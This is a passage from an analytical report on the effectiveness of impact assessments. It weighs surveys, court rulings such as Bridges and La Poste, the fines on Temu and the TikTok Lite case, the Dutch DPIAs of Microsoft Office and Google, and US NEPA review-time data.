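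The clearest sign of trouble with overlapping laws is how the platforms deal with their other assessments. Facebook's 2025 report refers to Meta's wider human rights due diligence but does not summarise the results or explain which of them matter for the EU. ECNL also found that no platform had meaningfully assessed how its systems affect privacy, although their advertising depends on large amounts of personal data. Perhaps the platforms thought their GDPR assessments covered privacy, but the public cannot check because those assessments can stay private. If they did think so, that would be the kind of shirking Sagan warned about, because they would be using each assessment as a reason to leave the problem to the other.

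The official overview does not establish whether the assessments are any good. Under the DSA, the Board is supposed to identify best practices for reducing risks, but neither of its two reports names any. The Board also warns readers not to treat anything in the second report as an assessment of whether platforms comply. Watolla criticised the first report for listing safeguards without considering whether they were reasonable or effective, and the same criticism applies to the second. The Board says the second report covers risks and not harms that have already occurred, so further reports of this kind would not show whether harm was falling. The report does mention the Commission's May 2026 decision that the marketplace Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. In that decision, the Commission judged an individual company's assessment, which the Board avoids doing.

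Some platforms have changed their products, whatever the quality of their reports. According to the European Board for Digital Services, some providers have raised the minimum age for livestreaming from 13 to 16, and some have introduced teen accounts with extra protection. But a company could have made these changes because of its risk assessment, a lawsuit or bad publicity, and the overview does not identify which.

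### What companies disclose about their suppliers

Walk Free, which campaigns against modern slavery, tested whether a duty to act on human rights produces better company statements than a duty only to disclose. Its report *Beyond Compliance*, produced with the data platform Wikirate, compares 99 statements under the due diligence laws of Norway, Germany and France with 126 under the British and Australian Modern Slavery Acts, which require reporting but not due diligence. It uses five measures: whether companies identified risks, reported incidents, described remedies, gave suppliers' workers a way to complain, and took preventive steps.

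The biggest difference they highlight was in complaints. Under the due diligence laws, 78% of companies reported a channel that suppliers' workers could use, compared with 41% under the Modern Slavery Acts. Results also varied between the three due diligence laws:

| Share of companies that disclosed | Germany (31) | France (31) | Norway (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one incident of exploitation | 58% | 26% | 24% |
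| A complaints channel for suppliers' workers | 97% | 81% | 59% |
| How they identify risks | 61% | 58% | 78% |

Walk Free's explanation is that companies report in detail on whatever the law specifically requires. Germany's law explicitly required companies to disclose incidents, and Norway's had more detailed rules on identifying risks. The gap in incident disclosure is large enough to take seriously even with so few companies, but Norway's lead over Germany on identifying risks could easily be chance.

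Walk Free's comparison is too weak to support its claim that well-designed due diligence laws are the "gold standard" for holding companies to account. The companies and reporting periods differed, as Walk Free acknowledges, and a large German carmaker may have had a complaints line long before the law required one. The researchers also measured what companies disclosed, not what happened to workers.

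A rise in reported incidents could mean progress or the reverse. German companies may have reported more exploitation because they looked harder, because their suppliers treated workers worse, or because the reporting form included a question about it. A company that reports no incidents could have excellent suppliers or could have avoided looking. Walk Free scores disclosure as good, which at least avoids rewarding silence but doesn't show whether workers are treated better.

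Many statements were also too vague to be much use. Under the due diligence laws, 74% of companies mentioned a process for putting things right, but only 11% of those described remedies centred on the affected workers, such as compensation. Very few companies reported how many workers had used the complaints channel. Without such figures, a telephone line that no one at the factory has heard of looks the same as one that gets dozens of calls a week and gets workers the wages they are owed.

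## Surveys and interviews with the people who do assessments

Documents leave out much of what happens during an assessment, so researchers have also asked the people involved. Practitioners can describe their working methods fairly reliably, but they are less reliable on what an assessment achieved because they have to guess what would have happened without it.

### What British practitioners think EIA changes

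*25 years of the UK EIA System* (Jha-Thakur and Fischer, 2016) reports a survey from spring 2011 with 181 respondents. Of these, 34% were consultants, 30% were public developers or officials, and only 8% were private developers. Most respondents belonged to professional bodies, such as those for planners and water engineers. The paper gives no response rate.

Limited changes to project plans were the main effect of EIA on decision-making according to 42% of respondents, while 13% said the main effect was extensive changes. Just over 4% said that it led to the most environmentally friendly option. More than a quarter said that it led decision-makers to consider the environment explicitly, and only about 2% saw no effect.

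England's Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog, cites these results when it says that EIA's effect on outcomes is unclear, stressing that "only" 13% saw extensive changes. But respondents were choosing the main effect. About 59% chose an answer in which the project changed, and some who chose "explicit consideration" may have seen projects change too. On the other hand, "extensive" has no fixed meaning, and an ecologist might use it for a moved access road that an engineer would call a detail.

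Practitioners gave more favourable answers when the question was worded more softly. In 2010 the Institute of Environmental Management and Assessment (IEMA), a professional body for people who do this work, asked whether the EU's EIA Directive contributes to effective protection of the environment and quality of life. More than two-thirds said it did so "always or often", according to IEMA's *Making an impact*. This is consistent with the 13% figure, since an EIA that adds a limit on night-time noise contributes something without changing the project much. Supporters and critics of EIA can therefore each cite a survey of British practitioners from about the same time.

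Jha-Thakur and Fischer also asked whether EIA influences projects early because developers expect to need one. About 10% of respondents said always, nearly a third said often and 38% said sometimes. This fits the Danish finding that developers modified about half of projects before applying.

### Requests for monitoring instead of simpler rules

The consultancy WSP surveyed 123 practitioners and 65 organisations in England and Northern Ireland for the OEP. Giesler and Howard (2023), in *Analysis of the environmental assessment regimes*, report that respondents rated EIA "57% effective" at securing environmental protection. Respondents gave this rating on a slider, so 57% is not the share of them who thought EIA worked.

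Assessments of the effects on protected nature sites scored 53% on the same kind of slider. This is a little surprising, because an authority must normally refuse a project that would harm such a site, whereas EIA only informs its decision. We would expect a higher score if practitioners thought the power to refuse mattered most. But only 10% of the practitioners called themselves experts in these assessments, compared with 62% for EIA, and the rating covered only the protected sites.

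The practitioners were clearer about what they wanted to change. The OEP published the number of responses for each suggestion, including these:

| Change to EIA | Responses |
|---|---|
| Better monitoring of actual impacts, to inform future assessments | 64 |
| Stronger monitoring after consent, with enforcement | 61 |
| Earlier consideration of the environment in design | 57 |
| More resources for regulators | 46 |
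| Stronger regulation | 19 |
| More public participation | 12 |
| Simpler regulation | 9 |

Respondents complained a lot about the length of EIA reports, but few asked for simpler rules. Giesler and Howard attribute the length more to officials' reluctance to leave topics out than to the rules. Officials are reluctant when they fear a legal challenge or lack the experience to judge what can be omitted, and lawyers often encourage this caution. A colleague told Giesler and Howard about a national agency whose regional teams differed in how willing they were to drop effects that consultants considered very unlikely.

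If that explanation is right, another assessment law could add a new report and also lengthen the existing ones, because officials would have another possible challenge to guard against. Shorter templates would not help much unless officials also felt safe leaving things out.

Only 3% of respondents wanted to replace EIA, while 76% wanted to modify it. The UK government was then preparing to replace EIA with a new system. It has since obtained the powers to do so, and its *Environmental Outcomes Reports* confirms that ministers intend to use them. Self-interest could explain both the respondents' reluctance to replace EIA and their request for more monitoring, since replacement would make some of their expertise obsolete and monitoring would create work for them. Their case for monitoring is still credible, because researchers who followed Danish projects found developers neglecting promised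 measures after construction.

### What practitioners say about overlapping laws

Few of these surveys asked about overlap directly. At a 2013 workshop in Liverpool on the strengths and weaknesses of British EIA, participants said that the growing number of environmental directives was causing duplicated effort, but they did not think that having many permits and laws was necessarily a weakness. One suggestion was that EIA acted as a "catchall" for issues that did not fit elsewhere. Only 25 people attended, and the event was called "Celebrating 25 years of EIA in the UK", so it was unlikely to attract EIA's harshest critics.

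Jha-Thakur and Fischer quote *The effectiveness of EIA as an instrument for environmental governance* (Arts, Runhaar and colleagues, 2012) as saying that EU pollution permits to some extent limited what EIA added for energy and industry projects. We would expect this if both laws cover the same plant's emissions. The permit already limits the plant's smoke, so an EIA has less left to change there, though it may still affect where the plant is built.

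### Who should write the report

In most countries the developer prepares the EIA report and so has a chance to play down the damage. In Denmark, at the time of these surveys, the public authority wrote it. If developers' bias were the main problem, Danish practitioners should have rated EIA as clearly more effective than practitioners elsewhere did.

*Theorising EIA effectiveness*, which used a nationwide Danish survey and expert interviews, concludes that giving the authority a larger role may make EIA more effective when this suits the authority's interests, but the evidence is weak. For example, a town council that wants to protect its lake may write a tougher report than a developer would, but one that wants the jobs from a new factory may not. The Danish public also had a powerful complaints system, which could explain some of EIA's influence regardless of who wrote the report.

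Surveys in other countries produced similar results. Arts and colleagues found that practitioners considered EIA about equally effective in the Netherlands and the UK, although the two countries govern it differently. *The effectiveness of environmental assessment in Flanders* (Runhaar, Gommers and colleagues, 2019) found that EIA in Flanders was about as effective as in Denmark, the Netherlands and the UK. Respondents in all four places gave the legal requirement as the main reason EIA was effective.

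*Environmental assessment in The Netherlands* draws on 443 survey responses and 20 interviews. Most respondents thought that assessment raised environmental awareness and contributed to protection, but they saw it mainly as something they had to do. Decision-makers seldom went beyond what the assessment and environmental law prescribed. A further legal duty might therefore secure another minimum standard without making anyone look for a better design.

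The agreement between countries is weaker evidence than it first appears. The British results in the comparison by Arts and colleagues come from the same 2011 survey of 181 people, so they do not confirm it independently. People may also judge EIA by what they expect from it. Jha-Thakur and Fischer cite an earlier survey in which Chinese respondents were more positive than British ones about assessments of plans, although China had less experience with them. Two countries with equal ratings could therefore have EIA systems of quite different quality.

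These surveys give little support for simply having the authority write the report instead of the developer. The Gujarat trial, in which plants could no longer choose their auditors, suggests it would be more promising to have the report written by someone who gains nothing from either conclusion.

### How organisations write their DPIAs

Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, surveyed people who had taken part in data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). They advertised the survey by email and on social media in March 2025 and received 29 usable responses. Data protection officers were the largest group (38%), and 62% of respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

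Hansen and colleagues describe most DPIA reports as "handwritten", meaning that staff write each one individually as an ordinary text document. About 90% of respondents used text templates, usually developed by their own organisation, and only two used specialised DPIA software. In 45% of cases the team had two to four people. Only 17% of teams included representatives of the people whose data was at stake.

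Coverage was weakest where several organisations handle the same data. For example, if a hospital stores patient records with a cloud company that uses a subcontractor for backups, the hospital must do the DPIA, but the other two know more about where the records go. In the survey, 86% asked outside processors for information, but only 38% involved third parties in describing the processing and 14% had a processor on the team. The major challenges respondents named most often were the complexity of the processing (79%) and lack of time (59%), while only 14% named unclear legal requirements.

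Two organisations can also share legal responsibility for the same data. In that case, one respondent's organisation lets each party do its own DPIA. The two parties might assess the risks independently, or they might just write the same description twice.

Copying is a realistic worry, because 31% of respondents used other DPIAs to identify risks and 41% used them to choose safeguards. Hansen and colleagues would like organisations to share more DPIAs so that teams can save time and learn from each other. A small clinic could benefit from a hospital's list of risks, but a shared library could also spread the hospital's omissions.

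These percentages are rough because only 29 people responded. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 14% would be compatible with a true share of about 5% to 30%. This sample was not random, and Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the people who answered are probably more involved in data protection than average, so typical practice may be worse. A survey of people who do DPIAs would also miss systems that were never assessed, and the Dutch auditors found many AI systems without any risk assessment when they asked government bodies about them.

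About 58% of respondents rated their own DPIAs good or very good, 38% rated them acceptable, and one person rated them poor. Hansen and colleagues asked about methods and quality, but not whether a DPIA had led anyone to collect less data or cancel a system.

### Due diligence before most companies had to do it

In 2020, when France had a due diligence law but most EU countries did not, the European Commission published a study on whether to introduce one for the whole EU. Smit, Bright and colleagues (2020), in *Study on due diligence requirements through the supply chain*, asked companies whether they did, or had ever done, human rights or environmental due diligence. Of the 175 that answered:

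- 37% had done due diligence covering all human rights, including the environment
- 34% had covered only certain areas, such as health and safety
- 7% had covered only the environment or climate
- 7% had done none
- 14% did not know

EU Reporter summarised the study as showing that only one in three EU businesses were currently doing due diligence. That summary leaves out the 34% with partial due diligence and counts companies that had ever done any as still doing it. It also applies the result to all EU businesses, although about 69% of the responding companies had more than 1,000 employees. Small companies are far more common and probably do less due diligence.

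Another 159 companies took part in the survey but skipped this question. The share of all 334 participants that had done full due diligence could therefore be anywhere from 19%, if none of those 159 had, to 67%, if all of them had. This range is too wide for the survey to serve as a reliable baseline for measuring what later laws changed.

Even the companies that did due diligence were selective about what it covered. Among those that answered a further question, 95% said their due diligence expressly covered labour rights and 92% health and safety, but only 42% said so for indigenous communities and 36% for land rights. A new due diligence law could add most on indigenous communities and land rights, and least where companies already have to follow employment and safety law.

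Companies also seemed to prefer one set of requirements to several. Three-quarters of the 134 that answered agreed that a single EU standard could benefit business. The question was about possible benefits and not costs, so this is weaker support for a new law than it sounds.

### How far to trust the answers

Many respondents earn their living from assessments. User research by the UK government found that developers and local councils increasingly hire consultants because they do not feel confident acting as the "competent expert" that the rules require. Consultants who say that EIA is worthwhile are therefore partly defending their own business. Morgan et al. (2012) were surprised to find so little research on how professional allegiances affect practitioners' views.

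Smit and colleagues' study shows that answers can vary widely with the respondent's position. Regulation with sanctions or fines was chosen as a main incentive for due diligence by 34% of businesses and 68% of other stakeholders, about half of whom came from campaign groups and other civil society organisations. The risk of lawsuits by affected people was chosen by 20% of businesses and 54% of other stakeholders. Companies may not like to admit that they respond to threats, and campaigners who want tougher laws have a reason to emphasise them.

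Self-interest does not explain all the answers, though. In Jha-Thakur and Fischer's survey, the most experienced respondents were slightly more pessimistic about EIA's effectiveness, although they had probably invested the most in it. About 14 private developers took part, and only about four people in the whole survey said that EIA had no effect, so most of the developers must have seen some effect unless many of them skipped the question.

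Surveys of professionals are more likely to miss applicants who dropped their projects. The Country Land and Business Association, which represents rural landowners, told Giesler and Howard that expensive surveys and delays lead some applicants to do this. A farmer who abandoned a reservoir for this reason is unlikely to belong to a planners' institute or receive its questionnaire, so researchers would probably not hear about the cost or the changed decision.

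Surveys also depend on memory, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Only about 2% of Jha-Thakur and Fischer's respondents thought that EIA in general had no effect. When Wood and Jones asked planning officers about particular projects, the officers thought EIA had made no difference to consent in almost half of cases. These results do not contradict each other, because consent is only one possible effect. But people answering a general question may remember the one EIA that led to a road being moved and forget several that changed nothing.

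Opinions and project records both indicate that most changes are modest, many happen early, and monitoring is poor. The 13% who saw extensive changes can't be compared with the similar share of US EISs in which comments changed the preferred alternative, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of projects.

Surveys and studies of actual outcomes agree less about major decisions. Most British respondents disagreed that EIA hardly influences controversial decisions, and the most experienced disagreed most confidently. Cashmore and colleagues, who reviewed outcome studies, concluded that EIA had a limited role in consent and design decisions, mainly because it was poorly integrated into decision-making. The outcome studies deserve more weight here, although they are older and practice may have improved since.

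Researchers could rely less on people's memories of the original plan by asking the project manager, before an assessment starts, to write down the intended route, size and safeguards, and how likely each is to change. After the decision, they could compare those notes with the approved project and ask the manager, the ecologist and an objector separately what caused each difference. Something other than the assessment could still have caused a change.

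## Court rulings, enforcement and case histories

Dated documents can partly make up for unreliable memories. For example, if a safeguard existed before anyone wrote the assessment, the assessment did not cause it. Judgments, enforcement decisions and internal papers released later often contain such dates and also show who had the power to insist on a change.

### Two departments and the same kind of chip

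In the mid-2000s, two US departments planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The E-Government Act required both to write a privacy impact assessment. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares what the two departments did.

The State Department wanted to put a chip in passports that would hold the printed details and a photograph. Border officers could read the chip without touching it, but a thief or someone looking for Americans in a crowd might be able to do the same. State's privacy impact assessment (PIA) took up a page and a half and did not mention radio technology, any privacy risk or any alternative. Yet officials had discussed the possibility of the chip being read secretly as early as January 2003. They did not request tests of its vulnerability until February 2005, several months after finishing the PIA. CDT (2008), a privacy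 advocacy group, told the Senate that most of State's PIAs were one or two pages long.

The passport still became safer. After public criticism, the State Department added shielding to the cover, a code to keep out unauthorised readers, and encryption, and the launch slipped by a year. These were real changes to the decision, but the PIA didn't cause them. The criticism also came too late to reopen the question of whether a passport needed a radio chip.

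The Department of Homeland Security wanted similar chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry, as part of its US-VISIT border system. Its two PIAs described the data flows, the risks and the department's planned responses. Bamberger and Mulligan give their combined length as 48 pages in one place and 41 in another. The department's privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and later PIAs and the final design reflected their concerns. The chip would hold only a number linked to a government database, so a thief who read it would not learn the visitor's name. State could not easily have copied this design because other countries' border officers must be able to read a passport, so the chips' different purposes may explain part of the contrast.

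Hardly anyone could have forced either department to do better. Nobody had yet challenged a PIA in court, and the White House budget office had left privacy to an analyst with little authority. Bamberger and Mulligan instead credit Homeland Security's privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who reported directly to the secretary and resisted attempts to edit the PIAs. She hired privacy specialists, placed some of them inside individual programmes, and helped set up a committee of outside experts to whom officials had to explain their plans. Her hiring of specialists resembles what happened at the dam-building agencies that had to hire fisheries scientists for their environmental reviews.

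The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two programmes, and Kelly was one of the people interviewed. Politics may also have mattered. Route Fifty's *Lieberman accuses DHS of violating E-Gov Act* (2003) reported that in December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman accused Homeland Security of breaking the law by not doing a PIA for US-VISIT. The first PIA came out early the next year.

Homeland Security abandoned the chips in 2007. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the PIA process contributed greatly to that decision. That seems generous, because the main problem was verifying identity rather than protecting privacy. The chip could show that a form had left the country, but not that the right person was carrying it. Government auditors had reported this flaw a month earlier, along with reliability problems in the trials.

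### Facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police began trials of live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers decided whether to act on a match. Ed Bridges took the force to court after the cameras scanned him while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. The force had assessed the same cameras twice, in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and in an equality impact assessment, which considers whether a policy might discriminate.

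In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police's data protection impact assessment was deficient and that the force had also failed in its duty to consider discrimination.

The DPIA was substantive. It explained that the cameras would process as many faces as possible and discussed the right to privacy, and the judges thought some of the criticisms of it were unfair. But it rested on the mistaken assumption that the force was respecting that right. The force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, so the scanning had no adequate legal basis. Because the DPIA did not identify this problem, it could not assess the resulting risks or propose measures against them. A second careful assessor might well have missed it too, since two High Court judges had examined the same scheme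 a year earlier and found it lawful.

Neither assessment had established whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The privacy regulator's lawyer argued that the DPIA should have addressed this, but the judges ruled that the point fell outside that part of the appeal. They considered it under the equality duty instead. This is one of the clearest examples of a second law covering a question the first left open.

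A police officer reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were false. The officer classed the people in 98.5% of the false alerts as "white north European", so about three false alerts involved anyone else. The force could not tell whether three was disproportionately many, because it did not know how many such people had walked past the cameras. It had deleted the data of almost everyone who did not trigger an alert. This protected privacy but made it impossible to check for discrimination using the live deployments. Separate teams writing separate assessments could easily overlook such a conflict.

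For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The Court of Appeal accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the police force could not leave its own duty to a supplier. Under a rule like this, a city buying software to sort benefit claims could not simply copy the supplier's error rate into both of its assessments.

The Court of Appeal declared that the police force had broken the law but did not order it to stop. The court rejected the argument that the two deployments were a disproportionate intrusion. Each side paid its own costs, according to the court's *Order* (2020).

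The force nevertheless paused its use of the cameras. In late 2021, it and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh police force to resume use of controversial facial recognition technology* (2023). The force ran trial deployments in Cardiff in 2022 to check for bias (Jacques, 2022, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*). The laboratory found minimal differences by race and sex at certain software settings, and in April 2023 the force announced that it would resume using the technology.

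In ITV's *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023), campaigners at Big Brother Watch objected that the system was still biased at other settings and would wrongly flag one person in 6,000. At that rate, there would be five false alerts if 30,000 people walked past the cameras in a day. The force replied that its use of the technology had not led to any wrongful arrests, which does not rule out officers having stopped people by mistake.

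Police use of facial recognition has since spread. In November 2026 Avon and Somerset Police (2026) announced a first deployment in Bath, using equipment and expertise from South Wales. The day before, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office had promised new legislation and an independent watchdog.

The police therefore kept using the cameras, but the case changed when and how they used them. The lawsuit also led to a proper test of the software, which most assessments do not achieve. The equality assessment had existed since April 2017 without prompting one.

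### A customer that Microsoft and Google could not ignore

The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security negotiates software contracts for the central government. In 2018 it commissioned a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft Office from the consultancy Privacy Company. The consultants intercepted the data that Office sent back instead of relying on Microsoft's description of its product. They found that Microsoft was collecting detailed information about how individual civil servants used Word and Outlook, sometimes including the subject lines of emails. The ministry published the DPIA, which listed high risks.

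Under the GDPR the government was responsible for these risks, but only Microsoft could remove them. Microsoft agreed to let customers reduce the data Office sent, explain what it collected and accept tighter contractual limits on how it used the data. By mid-2019 the ministry considered the high risks in the desktop version resolved, though not those in the web and mobile versions. Microsoft later offered similar contract terms to business customers around the world, so organisations that had never written a DPIA of Office benefited too.

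The ministry then did the same with Google's office software. Some high risks remained after the first negotiations, so the government and the organisations that buy software for Dutch schools and universities consulted the privacy regulator. It advised them to stop using the products unless Google fixed the problems before the next school year. Google agreed to changes in the summer of 2021.

These are probably the strongest examples of DPIAs that changed a product, but they are unusual. A dentist who wrote an equally good DPIA of Office would get no changes from Microsoft. Because many public bodies relied on one central DPIA, a mistake in it would have affected all of them, although the consultants' own measurements made a mistake less likely.

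### A reward scheme launched without an assessment

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for gift vouchers. The European Commission worried that this would be addictive, especially for children, and asked for the risk assessment. Five days later it opened proceedings over TikTok's failure to do the assessment before the launch, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within two days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

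The lack of an assessment for TikTok's scheme had more effect than most completed assessments do. The Commission didn't have to prove that the scheme had addicted anyone, because launching it without an assessment was itself a suspected breach. The Commission acted within weeks, when TikTok had little invested in the scheme. Nobody knows how much harm this prevented. A company that had filed a superficial assessment might have been harder to stop.

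### The fine on Temu

On 28 May 2026 the European Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, €200 million because the assessment it had written was inadequate. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the faults. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. It had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and had not properly considered how its recommendations and the influencers it pays to promote products might spread them.

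The Commission had a testing organisation buy products from Temu. A very high share of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child. Temu could have bought and tested some chargers itself. Its assessment had the same weakness as the one in the Cardiff case, where the organisation responsible did not measure how the product performed.

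Temu called the fine disproportionate. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, quotes the company as saying the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. That is a reasonable complaint about the delay, since the Commission took 19 months to decide after opening proceedings. But the Commission had also considered an interim assessment from 2025.

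Temu had until 28 August to submit an action plan, and the Commission accepted it on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the plan's five measures. Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform, use reliable metrics to check whether its safeguards work, and examine the limits of its moderation, the effect of its recommendations and how sellers manipulate the site. Temu has four months to produce a new interim assessment.

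So far, a €200 million fine has led to a promise of a better assessment. None of the five measures, as described, directly removes unsafe chargers from sale. The Commission is pursuing the sale of unsafe products separately. On 17 November it reached a preliminary view that Temu's product checks, moderation and penalties for sellers were ineffective, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. If that view is confirmed, it would also weaken Temu's claim that its systems had since improved.

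A different law, on consumer protection, produced changes that customers can see. In November 2024, consumer authorities complained to Temu about fake discounts, pressure selling and games such as "spin the wheel" that people had to play before they could shop. The European Commission announced in *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026) that Temu had committed to ending forced games and "almost sold out" messages in all its European versions. The Commission had also been investigating Temu's addictive design under the DSA since October 2024, and had not finished that part of the case when it imposed the fine.

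Both laws covered the same games. The one that led to their removal prohibits certain practices and does not depend on a risk assessment. National authorities can fine Temu 4% of turnover or more if it breaks its commitments. The overlap was useful here, but it is not evidence for adding another assessment.

### Slow progress in the French courts

The first judgment ordering a company to improve its plan under France's vigilance law came in December 2023, more than six years after the law passed. A union, SUD PTT, had sued the postal company La Poste, partly over undocumented migrants working for its delivery subcontractors. The Paris court found the company's list of risks too general to show which ones needed attention first. It ordered La Poste to write a more precise list, use that list as the basis for checking subcontractors, consult unions about a complaints channel and monitor whether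 its measures worked.

The court refused to order the specific protections the union wanted and set no daily fine for delay. An appeal court upheld the judgment in June 2025. After about three and a half years of litigation, the union had won a better plan, but no court had ordered La Poste to change a particular contract or working practice. A more precise list of risks may eventually lead managers to inspect the worst depots, but the judgments do not show whether it has.

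Other cases went worse for the plaintiffs. Environmental groups sued the oil company Total in 2019 over its project in Uganda. The parties argued for two years about which court should hear the case, and in 2023 a judge dismissed it on procedural grounds. One reason was that the groups' complaints had changed since their formal warning in 2019. Companies update their plans every year, so a slow case can easily end up addressing an outdated plan.

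### A product that Google narrowed before launch

Companies sometimes assess human-rights risks even when the law doesn't require it. In 2019 Google planned to sell a tool that recognises celebrities in films and other professional video, and asked the consultancy BSR to assess it. Someone could have misused a broad version to track activists or journalists who were only slightly famous. Google limited the tool to a fixed set of celebrities and to approved customers, mainly media companies, and let the celebrities opt out. Google said BSR's assessment was one of the influences on the design.

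Nobody outside Google could have required this. Google gave up little by making the changes, since it had not launched the product and film studios don't need to recognise activists. It had decided the year before not to sell general-purpose facial recognition for the time being, so it might have imposed some of the limits without BSR. It also had an obvious interest in presenting the assessment as influential.

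### What the effective cases have in common

| Case | Who pressed for a change | What they asked for | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US passport chip | Public critics | Protection against secret reading | Shielding, access code and encryption |
| South Wales cameras | Court | Reasonable steps to check for bias | Pause, tests, then use at tested settings |
| Microsoft Office | Large customer | Less data collection | New settings and contract terms |
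| TikTok Lite | Commission | Suspension of rewards | Permanent withdrawal |
| Temu, under the DSA | Commission | Better assessment | Plan for a better assessment |
| Temu, under consumer law | Consumer authorities | An end to misleading practices | Commitment to end them |
| La Poste | Court | More precise plan | Order for a more precise plan |

Organisations mostly did only what the party pressing them asked for. TikTok and Microsoft changed their products after facing demands about them. Temu's fine and the La Poste judgments concerned inadequate documents, and the remedy in each was a better document. This is partly because a court enforcing a procedural duty can usually enforce only the procedure. These cases also suggest that a large penalty for a poor assessment may achieve little unless someone then uses the improved assessment to demand a change.

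Google's tool and US-VISIT changed because people inside each organisation took the assessment seriously while the design was still open, so outside pressure was not always necessary. But it seems risky for a law to depend on such people. After Kelly resigned from Homeland Security, the privacy post stayed vacant for ten months, and Kelly's successor had much less experience of privacy policy.

New measurements mattered in several of the cases. Intercepted data gave the Dutch ministry something specific to negotiate about, and test purchases undermined Temu's estimate of its own risks. In the TikTok Lite case, the Commission relied instead on the absence of an assessment.

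Nearly all of the successes involved software or a product that the company had barely launched. Microsoft can change a setting for millions of users in one update. The same pressure might achieve less for an environmental assessment, because a roads agency cannot move a half-built motorway.

These cases show what can happen but not how often, because lawyers bring the cases they hope to win, regulators announce their fines, and researchers write about assessments in which something happened rather than those that were filed and forgotten. Even the successful assessments may not be typical of the organisations that carried them out. Homeland Security's assessments of US-VISIT won praise as a model for other agencies, but according to government figures for 2006, the department had no complete and current PIA for 76% of the systems that needed one.

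## Records of time, cost and litigation

Agencies log when each full review starts and ends, so government records include routine projects, which most case histories leave out. Because agencies seldom log why a review took so long, the records are much better evidence of delay than of its causes.

### How long US reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality (2020), the White House office that oversees NEPA, examined 1,276 EISs published from 2010 to 2018. The mean time from the notice that opens a review to the agency's decision was 4.5 years, which is the figure usually cited for a US EIS. The median was 3.5 years, because a few very slow reviews raised the mean.

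Reviews have since become faster, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025):

| Period | Median years to final EIS | Median years to decision | Mean years to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2021–2024 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023 gave agencies two years to finish an EIS, but most of the drop in completion times came earlier. The median time to a final EIS fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021, and then to 2.2 in 2024. With a median of 2.2 years, at least half of the statements finished in 2024 must have begun before the Act passed.

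Recorded review times also include periods when nobody is working on the review. If a developer runs out of money and the agency stops for a year, that year is counted as environmental review. Agencies have not tracked such pauses consistently. The Council also excluded reviews that agencies withdrew, so its data may omit a project that its developer abandoned after six years.

These times apply only to the 1% or so of NEPA reviews that are EISs. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analysed the largest public collection of NEPA documents for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes zero-emission energy. Of about 32,000 energy-related reviews, 91% were categorical exclusions, the lightest kind, which take days or weeks. Many exclusions cover research grants or administrative tasks, and one large power line may matter more than hundreds of them, so the figure doesn't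 show that NEPA is irrelevant to 91% of energy construction.

The 2023 Act also limited the main text of an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. After it passed, the average length of energy EISs fell from 317 pages to 269, but 35% of them still exceeded 300. Zapatka and Landau did not count appendices, so agencies may have shortened the main text partly by moving material there.

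Their data also suggest how long a second assessment takes when it builds on a first. Agencies sometimes review a whole programme and then write a narrower "tiered" review for each site. For low-carbon energy, the median tiered EIS took 593 days, compared with 1,087 for a standard one, but the median programme review took another 914. One project that needed both would take about 1,507 days, while two projects sharing a programme review would average 1,050 each, slightly less than a standard EIS. These comparisons are rough, because medians do not strictly add up and the samples are small. Faster reviews may also lead to more environmental damage, as the Wyoming wells that relied on old assessments disturbed more land than those with new ones.

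### Wind, solar and geothermal projects

Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* looked at large renewable power plants that completed a NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. An EIS took an average of 27 months from opening notice to decision for 32 solar projects and 45 months for 16 wind projects. Both averages are shorter than the 54-month average for all projects. Only three geothermal plants needed an EIS. Another 13 had a shorter environmental assessment, and eight of the 12 assessments with usable dates took more than a year.

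These plants were mostly on federal or tribal land. They supplied about 10% of the solar capacity that the country added in those years and 3.7% of the wind capacity, since most solar and wind farms are on private land and need no federal review. Speeding up NEPA reviews would therefore do little directly for most solar and wind farms. But some developers may have chosen private land to avoid NEPA, in which case the low percentages are partly an effect of the law. The sample also leaves out projects whose developers gave up before the review ended.

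Much of the waiting happened outside the formal review. Of the 21 solar projects with a known application date, 12 waited more than two years for the review to begin. After approval, nine of 24 projects took at least four more years to start operating or were still not operating at the end of 2023.

Eleven of the solar reviews took longer than two years:

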